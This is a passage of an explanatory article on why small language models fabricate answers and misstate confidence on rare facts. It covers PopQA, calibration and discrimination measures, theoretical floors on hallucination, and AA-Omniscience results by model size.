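# Hallucination and Miscalibration of Small Language Models on Rare Facts

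## What counts as a rare fact, a fabricated answer and a calibrated model

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. It can answer factual questions because its internal numbers come to encode some of what that text states. Hallucination usually means a reply that is fluent, specific and false. Miscalibration is a mismatch between the confidence attached to a model's answers and how often those answers are right. Both problems are worst on obscure subjects, and small models are reputed to have both more than large ones do. Whether that is true depends on the quantity measured, and the literature uses the same words for different quantities.

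Lazar Ristovski directed *The White Suit*, a film shown at Cannes in 1999. A model asked "Who was the director of The White Suit?" can correctly name Ristovski, or it can abstain by replying "I don't know". It can also give a fabricated answer, meaning a specific, plausible and false answer given as if known. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 answered this question with Sachin Kundalkar, an Indian film director with no connection to the film. A reader who has never heard of the film cannot tell this answer from the right one.

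*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test suite from Meta, defines "hallucination" more narrowly, as output that conflicts with the model's training text or the user's input. If a model's training text ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination under this definition. The two definitions nearly always agree on settled facts, such as who directed a 1999 film. They differ when the training text itself contains the mistake. Outsiders can seldom check that, so in practice tests compare the reply with a reference answer.

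### Which models are small

Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Anyone can count the parameters of an "open-weight" model, which its developer has released for download. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models range from 0.5 billion to more than 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 comes in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion. No agreed line separates small models from large ones. A cutoff of about 14 billion is convenient because a model of that size takes up roughly 7 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, which fits on an ordinary graphics card.

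"Small" is harder to define for closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell cheaper, smaller tiers, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku, but publish no parameter counts for them. "Small" then means only "the smallest tier of its family", and such a model may well have more than 14 billion parameters. Because its size is unknown, it can't go on a chart of hallucination against size.

### Estimating how rare a fact is

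Ideally, researchers would measure a fact's rarity by counting how often it appears in the text a model learned from. Most developers keep that text private, and even with a public corpus, matching billions of words to the people or films they refer to takes enormous computation. Mallen and colleagues used an easier substitute, the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article, assuming that people write more about the things they look up.

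Their dataset, PopQA, has about 14,000 English questions. Each starts as a triple from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. A triple has a subject (The White Suit), a relationship (director) and an object (Lazar Ristovski). A template for each of 16 relationships turns the triple into a question. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for PopQA* lists page views for the subject and for the answer. The researchers favoured well-known subjects when sampling, because a random draw would have produced almost only obscure ones. An overall PopQA score is therefore an average over a mixture they chose, and is a poor guide to how a model would do on the questions people actually ask.

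A subject's popularity predicted accuracy for nearly every relationship. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 15%, a 20-billion-parameter model 16% and GPT-3 19%. Over the whole set, the 20-billion-parameter model scored 25% and GPT-3 35%. Most of the gain from size came from well-known subjects. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the method is still used.

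Popularity seems to be a reasonable substitute for how often a concept appears in training data. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.814 between a popularity score and the number of mentions in The Pile, a public training corpus, for 525 concepts (1 means that both measures give the same order, 0 that the orders are unrelated). In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared page views with signals of familiarity inside 22 open models and found an average correlation of 0.70.

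For obscure subjects, page views are a much worse guide to how often a subject is mentioned in training data. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, were able to count mentions exactly because the OLMo models come with their full training corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types (people, places, organisations, artworks and products) and kept the 200 of each type with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most. Over all the entities they kept, page views and mentions correlated at 0.755. Among the rarest 200 of each type, the correlation averaged 0.10, and for people it was 0.003.

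The first figure is inflated because it leaves out the middle of the range, and the second is lowered because any correlation shrinks inside a narrow band. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model had partly picked up an ordering within the rare band that page views did not capture. When the researchers asked it which of two names was more popular, its choices correlated with the true counts at 0.28 in that band.

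*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.351 between page views and mentions for 35,868 entities. I would put less weight on this result because the mentions come from a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles in which ESPN, the American sports broadcaster, appears once.

A single count per subject also doesn't account for subjects with several names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda et al., 2026) asked the same PopQA questions twice, once with the title of the subject's Wikipedia article and once with another name that redirects to it, such as Edson Arantes do Nascimento for Pelé. With Pythia-12B, an open model of 12 billion parameters, using the other name changed whether the answer was right in 23.7% of pairs. A famous subject can also have obscure facts. *LMEnt* (Gottesman,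 Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) counted the passages that mention both the subject and the answer. Its models, which have at most 1 billion parameters, answered 7.4% of PopQA questions correctly overall and 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together.

Page views are good enough to identify obscure questions but poor at ranking them by obscurity. Accuracy will probably look flatter at the obscure end when plotted against page views than when plotted against true counts.

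### How much a model knows and how often it guesses

Suppose a test has *N* questions, of which a model gets *c* right and *w* wrong and abstains on the rest. Accuracy is *c*/*N*. The error share is *w*/*N*, the wrong answers divided by all questions. The guess rate is *w*/(*N* − *c*), the wrong answers divided by the questions that the model did not get right. Multiplying and dividing the error share by (*N* − *c*) gives

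$$\frac{w}{N}=\frac{N-c}{N}\times\frac{w}{N-c}$$

or, in words, error share = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate.

Ignoring lucky guesses, the share of questions a model gets wrong is the share it doesn't know multiplied by the share of those it guesses on. Here, a model "knows" an answer if it returns the right one. Suppose a small model knows 10% of a test, a large one knows 50%, and both guess on 60% of the questions they don't know. The small model is wrong on 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of all questions and the large one on 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, even though both have the same tendency to guess. If the small model's guess rate falls to 30%, it is wrong on 27% of questions, fewer than the large model. But it still knows only 10% of the test, and it abstains on 63% of the questions, compared with 20% for the large model.

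Lucky guesses raise measured accuracy and slightly lower the measured guess rate. If one guess in ten happened to be right, the small model in the first case would score 15.4% instead of 10%, and its measured guess rate would be 57% instead of 60%. The identity still holds for the measured figures, but accuracy then includes some lucky guesses. Luck matters a lot on some PopQA questions. Mallen and colleagues found that models often answer with the most common option, such as red for a colour, and can infer a person's nationality from their name.

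*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, uses "hallucination rate" for what is called the guess rate above. Bang and colleagues use the same term for wrong answers divided by answers attempted. Their results on short questions drawn from Wikipedia show how far the two measures can diverge. The error shares and guess rates below are calculated from their published percentages.

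| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong (error share) | Guess rate | Wrong among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.7% | 83.1% | 8.2% | 9% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7% | 13.9% | 73.4% | 84% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 4.1% | 43.3% | 91% | 45% |

Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o are about equally bad in the last column, but GPT-4o's guess rate is ten times as high and its error share five times as high, although it answers far more questions correctly. The two small models differ little in accuracy but enormously in how often they guess, so size alone can't explain the gap between them. Llama abstains on 83% of questions and probably withholds some correct answers, so its 8.7% accuracy likely understates how many it could answer correctly.

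### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is a number attached to an answer. It may come from the probabilities that the model assigns to words, or the model may write it out as a percentage. A model is calibrated if the number matches the facts over many answers: of the answers given at 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

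$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

A score of zero is perfect. The table lists ten made-up example answers, four of them correct, with the confidence that two hypothetical models might assign to each.

| Answer | Outcome | Confidence, model A | Confidence, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | right | 90% | 40% |
| 3 | wrong | 90% | 40% |
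| 4 | right | 90% | 40% |
| 5 | wrong | 90% | 40% |
| 6 | wrong | 50% | 40% |
| 7 | wrong | 50% | 40% |
| 8 | right | 50% | 40% |
| 9 | wrong | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | wrong | 50% | 40% |

Model A is badly overconfident. Three of its five answers at 90% confidence are right, as is one of its five at 50%. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 30 points in both groups, so its ECE is 0.30. Model B gives every answer 40% confidence, and 40% of its answers are right. Its ECE is therefore 0, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to believe.

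Model B lacks discrimination. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Four right and six wrong answers make 24 pairs. For model A, the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. For model B, all 24 pairs tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

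Subtracting 30 points from each of A's figures would make A perfectly calibrated without changing the order of its answers, and recalibration methods work in roughly this way. No such adjustment helps B, because B gives all ten answers 40%, and any rule that changes that figure would still give all ten the same one.

The difference matters once a model may abstain. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. When both models answer all ten questions, each has 100% coverage and 60% risk. If A answers only at 90% confidence, its coverage falls to 50% and its risk to 40%. A's error share drops from 60% to 20% and its guess rate from 100% to 29%, but it loses one right answer, number 8. Any confidence cut-off for B keeps either all ten answers or none.

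Real models can come close to B. Abdallah and colleagues gave 22 open models, of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions with four options and recorded the probability on the option each model chose. The average probability stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the chosen name had few page views or many, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for the little-viewed names to 0.03 for the most-viewed. The test's design explains part of that fall, since several versions pair an obscure right answer with more famous wrong ones, so a famous choice is almost bound to be wrong, but it doesn't explain why confidence didn't fall as well.

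## How a missing fact becomes a fabricated answer

A model can give a false birthday without having stored anything false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year.

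### Why next-word training yields a plausible date

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word. Training scores each prediction by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next word. If the text contains many sentences of the form "her birthday is [date]", the model soon learns to predict a date after "is". But the correct date depends on the person, and the model can learn it only from text about that person.

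When a person is missing from the training text, a model minimizes its expected loss on their birthday by giving each day of the year a probability of about 1/365. The expected loss is then ln 365, or about 5.9. Putting 90% on one arbitrary day and spreading the rest evenly over the others raises it to about 8.2, because the chosen day is almost always wrong. "I don't know" is also a poor prediction, because people who write "her birthday is" nearly always give the date, and people who don't know it rarely write the sentence.

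Training therefore leaves the model with a flat distribution over dates, which accurately reflects the training text. When the model answers, software draws one date from this distribution and presents it in the same form as a date the model had stored. The drawn date is wrong 364 times in 365. If the software always takes the most likely word instead, the reader gets the same wrong date every time.

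Questions about a film's director work the same way, except that the distribution is more uneven. The model has learned that a name follows and that some kinds of name go with some kinds of title, so it produces a name that fits. This is probably why GPT-3 credited *The White Suit* to an Indian director.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) traces hallucination to using one probability distribution for both predicting and writing text. Its example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. "Sandwich" is a good prediction after "tuna", and a phone keyboard should suggest it. But if a program writes such sentences by drawing one likely word after another, nearly all of them will be false.

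### The floor set by facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala proved that, under idealised conditions, a well-trained predictor must hallucinate at some minimum rate. Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as who ate what on which day, which nobody can work out from other facts. It leaves out systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, because a model can learn the rule behind them. The conditions are:

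- Each training document states at most one arbitrary fact, every stated fact is true, and the documents are independent draws from one unchanging source.
- False statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training text, all statements absent from it are equally likely to be true. The paper calls this regularity.
- The model writes without a prompt.

The theorem also uses its own sense of calibration, which compares the model's output with real text rather than confidence with accuracy. If a model is calibrated, any group of statements that it generates with about the same probability makes up the same share of its output as of real text. Miscalibration, or Mis, measures the mismatch on a scale from 0 to 1.

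Let *n* be the number of training documents, MF the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by *n*, and *R* the ratio of true statements to false ones. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\mathrm{MF}-\mathrm{Mis}-\frac{3R}{\varepsilon}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\varepsilon)}{n}}$$

MF, the share of training documents whose fact appears only once, estimates how often a new document would state a fact that the training text lacks. The idea goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose we set aside one training document at random. The chance that no other document states its fact equals MF, and the document we set aside stands in for a new one. If ten documents state the facts A, A, A, B, B, C, C, D, E and F, three of them state a fact that none of the other nine contains, so about 30% of future documents should state something new.

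If 30% of real text states facts absent from training, a calibrated model must devote close to 30% of its output to statements absent from training. Treating statements in groups can't shift much of this share to facts the model has seen, because unseen statements are far more numerous. The training text doesn't show which unseen statements are true, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of the 30% is hallucination.

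Suppose a million posts each report one person's lunch, half a million of those lunches appear only once, and there are a million possible false reports for each true one. With ε = 0.01, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.006. A perfectly calibrated model then hallucinates in at least 49% of the lunch reports it writes.

A model could avoid stating falsehoods by memorising the training documents and repeating them at random. But it would never state a new fact, whereas half of real lunch posts do. Its miscalibration would therefore be about 0.5, and the floor on its hallucination rate would fall to zero. Kalai and Vempala also constructed a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is at most MF, so a floor that holds in general cannot be much higher than MF.

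Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, present the first empirical test. They trained very simple models, which choose each item from the previous one alone, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They changed how often records repeated to raise the share of one-off facts from 0 to 100%, and the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows such a shallow slope because miscalibration rose too. The coefficients varied considerably with the type and capacity of the model, so the share of one-off facts is a poor predictor of any particular model's hallucination rate.

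### Generating answers and recognising true ones

The 2024 theorem rarely gives a useful lower bound on the hallucination rate for birthdays. Each correct date has only 364 wrong alternatives, so with ε = 0.01 the third term, which is subtracted from the bound, is 300/364, or 0.82. That is enough to cancel almost any bound. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues replaced the theorem with a more general result that also covers prompts and the reply "I don't know".

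They start from a classification task. A judge sees answers, half of them taken from true training text and half picked at random from the possible errors, and must label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as the judge if one counts an answer as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/*K*, where *K* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If the training text contains no errors, then for any base model (a model after pretraining and before any further training)

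$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{V}{K}-\delta$$

Here *V* is the largest number of valid responses to any question, and δ is a calibration gap, the difference between the total probability of responses above the threshold under the model and the total probability of the same responses in real text.

The proof covers the judge's two kinds of error. If the judge accepts a false answer, the model must give that answer a probability above 1/*K*. The same answer makes up at most 1/(2*K*) of the judge's test on that question, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's errors as to the judge's. If the judge rejects a true answer, the model has given that answer too little probability. The total probability below the threshold is nearly the same in the model and the text, so the model must have given the missing amount to other responses below the threshold,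 few of which are true.

Suppose a model is asked for the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally likely to be asked about. It has stored 800 of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each of the other 200 people. The judge makes no mistakes on the 800. For the 200, every date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the true dates. True dates make up half of its test, so its misclassification rate is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. With δ at zero and one valid answer per person, the formula gives an error rate of at least 20% − 0.3% = 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

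Kalai and colleagues then derived a new floor for arbitrary facts. The singleton rate is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples *N*. With 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;\text{singleton rate}-\frac{2}{K}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

In their example, 20% of birthday facts appear once in the text, so they expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. With δ at zero, the exact lower bound is 18% when *N* is 100 million and 8% when *N* is one million. They also proved that when *N* is 100 million, some calibrated model errs on no more than about 20.1% of birthdays.

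The error rate in these formulas is the share of answers that are wrong when questions come up as often as they do in the training text, so Einstein's birthday counts many times. On a test about obscure people, a base model should do worse than the singleton rate suggests.

### What a small model adds

Neither floor depends on the number of parameters. The same minimum applies to a model with one billion parameters and a model with a trillion if they learn from the same text and are equally well calibrated. The floor concerns facts that the text never states. Facts stated once are used only to estimate how many unstated facts there are, and a model may well store a fact that it saw once.

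Model size matters for facts that the training text does state. Kalai and Vempala point out that the titles of books and articles usually appear many times, on publishers' pages, in indexes and on authors' CVs, so few should be missing from a large corpus. Their theorem therefore does not explain why models are notorious for inventing references. One explanation they offer is limited capacity, since the parameters must also encode everything else in the text.

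In the 2025 framework, the misclassification rate stays high whenever no setting of the parameters would let the model reliably separate correct statements from incorrect ones. The paper's extreme example is a trigram model, which sees only the previous two words. It must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model is wrong at least half the time. A small modern model is not that limited, but if it has failed to store a birthday that it saw fifty times, it can't answer any better than if it had never seen it. It can still be well calibrated in the sense the proof requires, which is only a small calibration gap at one threshold. Next-word training closes that gap in any model flexible enough to scale its higher probabilities up or down.

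Toy experiments produce capacity errors even when no facts are rare. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports that its smallest model, with 1,930 parameters, got 8.2% of a set of capital cities right, while one with 6,220 parameters got them all. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes a 35-million-parameter model trained on invented biographies of 15,000 people. After seeing each fact 5,780 times in various wordings, it recalled 83.8% of them. Because the researchers chose the number of people to make the model struggle, the result shows that capacity errors happen but gives little evidence of how common they are in real small models.

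### Training models of several sizes on a knowledge graph

With an ordinary model, it is hard to tell whether a wrong answer concerns a fact that was missing from the training text or one that was there but that the model did not retain. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) removed that uncertainty by training models from scratch only on facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of triples like those behind PopQA. The five models had from 3.15 million to 1.61 billion parameters, not counting the tables that represent words. The smallest training set was 1% of the data, about 6.5 million triples, and the next was ten times as large.

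Each triple appeared once per pass through the data. The researchers varied the number of passes from 1 to 200 on the smallest set and from 1 to 20 on the middle one. They then gave each model a subject and a relationship and had it generate the object. An answer counted as a hallucination if it matched no object listed for that pair. The models had no way to abstain, so the hallucination rate is one minus accuracy.

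On the same facts, larger models and longer training generally produced fewer hallucinations. The largest model, after the longest training on the smallest set, still got about 5% of the facts it had seen wrong. It had about 250 parameters per fact, while the smallest model had about one for every two facts. Always choosing the most likely answer cut the error rate from 5% to about 1.5%, but the model then gave fewer of the right answers to questions that had several, such as who wrote a paper. With model size and number of training passes unchanged, training on ten times as many facts raised the hallucination rate, which is consistent with a capacity limit.

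Getting close to the lowest hallucination rate for a model of a given size took 20 or more passes, at a time when developers usually trained for one or a few. On triples the models had not seen, every model had a hallucination rate of at least 50%, and many passes eventually raised it. Real training text repeats popular facts in many wordings, which probably has a similar effect to extra passes. This repetition helps much less with facts about obscure people.

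Hron and colleagues also tested how easily a detector could catch the errors. They had each model generate five answers to every question in its training set, then trained detectors on top of the same model to judge which answers were hallucinated. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, a detector that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate, so they relied on AUC-PR instead of accuracy. AUC-PR is the area under the curve that plots the share of alarms that are justified against the share of errors caught. The larger the model, the lower the detectors' AUC-PR, even though their accuracy was higher.

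The paper wrongly treats AUC-PR as independent of how often a model errs. A detector that raises alarms at random has an AUC-PR of about 0.5 on a model that is wrong half the time and about 0.05 on one that is wrong 5% of the time. Consider a detector that flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. On the first model 89% of its alarms are justified, and on the second only 30%, although it separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on both. So the experiment supports the conclusion that the few remaining errors of a large model are hard to catch without many false alarms, but it doesn't establish that right and wrong answers become harder to tell apart as models grow. AUROC would have been a better test of that because it doesn't change with the error rate.

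The experiment is from 2024, and its models were small even then. Later work has used more realistic training text. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses invented biographies in varied wording, with six attributes per person and no fact that can be inferred from another. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) reports from synthetic graphs that hallucinations can appear while the training loss is still falling. The 2024 results hinted at this, as the hallucination rates of two mid-sized models began to rise late in training without a matching rise in loss.

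*It's All Training* (2026) describes general-purpose models of 56 million to 600 million parameters trained entirely on synthetic text, and reports that capacity predictions from controlled experiments held for these models. It also reports that more training kept helping well past the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which fits the finding that models need many passes over a fact to learn it. Both claims come from the models' developers, so independent replication would help.

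### Guessable facts and permission to abstain

Regularity is the condition most likely to fail for real rare facts. A name often indicates a person's nationality, so the possible answers are far from equally likely even when the training text never mentions the person. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) shows that under the original conditions a model can almost never state a true fact absent from its training text. The paper replaces regularity with a set of plausible candidates, each with a chance of being true that is neither tiny nor close to one. If that chance is one half, a model that guesses among these candidates makes one true discovery for every hallucination.

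In materials science and genomics, researchers trained open-weight models on data with different shares of one-off facts, and higher shares led to more correct discoveries. For questions about obscure people, this means the floor is too high for nationality and about right for birthdays.

More basically, both theorems apply to models that imitate text, and neither shows that a model allowed to abstain has to fabricate. Vempala pointed out in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Such a program is consistent with their formula because it abstains far more often than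 people do in writing, which makes δ large. It can still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text doesn't by itself remove the floor on errors. For their upper bound, Kalai and colleagues constructed a calibrated model that abstains on an unseen question exactly as often as the text does for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. This model has to check whether the training text answered the question, so it would make no errors if it replied "I don't know" whenever the text had no answer. A model could in principle detect that the text never mentions a person, even though it can't determine that person's birthday.

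Breaking the match between a model and its training text does reduce hallucination in practice. When Miao and Kearns deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, hallucination fell by up to 40%, although the share of one-off facts stayed the same. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations.

Post-training can teach a model to abstain much more often than imitating text can, because it can reward abstention directly. However, most current tests give no credit for abstaining and so favour guessing. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on Bang and colleagues' questions far more often than most people who write about a subject admit ignorance, so imitation of text alone is unlikely to explain its abstentions.

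## Fabrication rates by model size on obscure questions

A small model may fabricate more because it knows less or because it guesses more, and a test that gives no credit for abstaining can't show which. Jackson and colleagues designed AA-Omniscience to measure both knowledge and guessing. The first version, released in November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other recognised sources, and rewrote or dropped ambiguous ones. The researchers tried the questions on models from many leading laboratories to keep the test hard.

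To answer one AA-Omniscience question, a model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8). The grading instructions include an example question about which county contained the farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas case (Faulkner County). Few people outside a specialty know such things, but the researchers did not count how often the facts appear in training text. AA-Omniscience is therefore a test of difficult facts, which probably overlap heavily with rare ones.

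The models had no search tools and were instructed that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal question, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions. It runs from −100 to 100, and partially correct answers and abstentions count as zero. The guess rate groups partially correct answers with those the model did not get right.

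The index equals accuracy minus error share, so any two of the published figures give the rest. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the paper.

### Accuracy and guess rate by size

Among open-weight models, accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, but the guess rate showed no such trend. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, scored better on the index than models of similar size and some larger ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat the larger Kimi K2 models from the Chinese company Moonshot on the index because its guess rate of 51% was one of the lowest, even though a Kimi model was among the most accurate.

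Claude 4.5 Haiku, from the smallest tier of Anthropic's family, had the lowest guess rate, at 26%. Jackson and colleagues report that figure in their paper, though their announcement gives both 26% and 28%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus, both from higher tiers, had guess rates of 48%. The two most accurate models, xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, each got 39% of the questions right and had guess rates of 64% and 81%, respectively.

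Haiku got 16% of the questions right, and Opus 4.1 got 36%. Haiku's wrong answers work out to about 22% of all questions, and Opus 4.1's to about 31%. The two lowest attempt rates among the models were 42% and 65%. The 42% is almost certainly Haiku's, because its right and wrong answers add up to only 38% of the questions.

Haiku answers a smaller share of all questions incorrectly than Opus 4.1 because it abstains on so many, but the answers it does give are less reliable. Excluding partial answers, 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 46% of Opus 4.1's.

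For much smaller models, the index alone is enough to set limits on accuracy and guess rate. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives scores of −78 for Qwen3-1.7B, −66 for Qwen3-8B and −23 for DeepSeek V3.2, all with reasoning switched on. The two Qwen models have 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V3.2 has more than 600 billion. A score of −78 means that wrong answers outnumber right ones by 78% of the whole test, so Qwen3-1.7B got at least 78% of the questions wrong and at most 11% right, and its guess rate is at least 78%. Qwen3-8B has an accuracy of at most 17% and a guess rate of at least 66%.

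Many combinations of correct answers, wrong answers, and abstentions would give DeepSeek's index score of −23. For example, it could have answered 38% of the questions correctly and guessed at nearly all the others, or answered 10% correctly and abstained on most of the rest.

### The October 2026 version

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the benchmark, moved to a new version with 3,000 questions (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The firm removed saturated questions, presumably those that most models already answered correctly, and most models score lower as a result (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*). Scores on the two versions are not comparable. Accuracy should fall more than the guess rate, since questions that a model gets right don't count toward its guess rate.

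In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (the index's new name) at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guess rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Cohere's Command A+ at 14%.

These leaders differ widely in how much they know and how often they guess. Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score imply that it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly, which makes its guess rate roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. Argon guesses even less often than Carbon, but it is not in the top three by net score, so its accuracy must be below 50%.

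Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its Intelligence Index, where accuracy carries a weight of 10% and the share of non-guesses 5%. A small model that gets 9% right and guesses at everything else earns 0.9 of those 15 points, but it would earn 5 if it refused every question. A model as accurate as Fable 5.1 would lose points by doing so.

### Splitting a gap into missing knowledge and guessing

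Because error share = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate, the gap between two models' error shares splits into a part that comes from knowledge and a part that comes from guessing. Let *M* be the share of questions that a model does not get right, *G* its guess rate and *E* its error share. For two models, 1 and 2,

$$E_1-E_2=(M_1-M_2)\,\frac{G_1+G_2}{2}+(G_1-G_2)\,\frac{M_1+M_2}{2}$$

The first term is the part due to missing knowledge, and the second is the part due to guessing. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the split is exact. Each difference is weighted by the average of the other quantity, so neither model has to serve as the baseline.

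The table applies the formula to three pairs of models. The figures for the first pair come from Bang and colleagues' questions on Wikipedia, and the figures for the other two come from AA-Omniscience. A plus sign means the first model in the pair does worse on that measure.

| Pair | Not right (*M*) | Guess rate (*G*) | Error share (*E*) | Gap from missing knowledge | Gap from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
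| Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o | 87.3% and 47.4% | 84% and 91% | 73.4% and 43.3% | +35.0 points | −4.9 points |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.1 Opus | 84% and 64% | 26% and 48% | 21.8% and 30.7% | +7.4 points | −16.3 points |
| LFM2-8B-A1B and LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 92.7% and 91.3% | 92.5% and 36.5% | 85.8% and 33.4% | +0.9 points | +51.5 points |

Qwen2.5-7B is wrong far more often than GPT-4o. It guesses slightly less often, despite small models' reputation for bluffing, so missing knowledge accounts for more than the whole gap in error rates.

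Of the two Claude models, Haiku knows less than Opus 4.1 but also guesses less readily, and these differences have opposite effects on its error rate. If Haiku guessed as readily as Opus 4.1, it would be wrong on about 40% of all questions instead of 22%. Haiku probably withholds some answers that it would have got right, so part of the 7.4 points in the knowledge column reflects caution, and its knowledge is closer to Opus 4.1's than the accuracy figures suggest.

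The third pair is two Liquid AI models of the same size, about 8 billion parameters each. The company describes the newer one as small enough for an entry-level laptop. In Liquid AI's own comparison, reproduced in Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B*, accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, from 7.3% to 8.7%, while the guess rate fell by 56 points. The company attributes the improvement to reasoning, more pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning.

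The newer LFM model's index is −24.7, almost the same as DeepSeek V3.2's, although it gets fewer than one question in eleven right and still gives nearly four wrong answers for every right one. The developer reported these figures, but a 56-point change is too large to come from small differences in test setup.

### Fabricated claims in longer answers

People often ask for an explanation with sources, and a model can then fabricate a detail in an otherwise sound answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model read each of the first two answers and asked a follow-up question, so every conversation had three turns. The instructions required the tested model to cite a source for its factual claims.

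For the first three subjects, the researchers sampled 100 opening questions and drew up to five claims from each answer, for at most 1,500 claims per subject. A judge built on GPT-5-mini then searched the web, opened the cited source in full where it could, and checked whether the source existed exactly as cited and supported the whole claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. A programming answer counted as hallucinated if it contained an invented package, function or argument.

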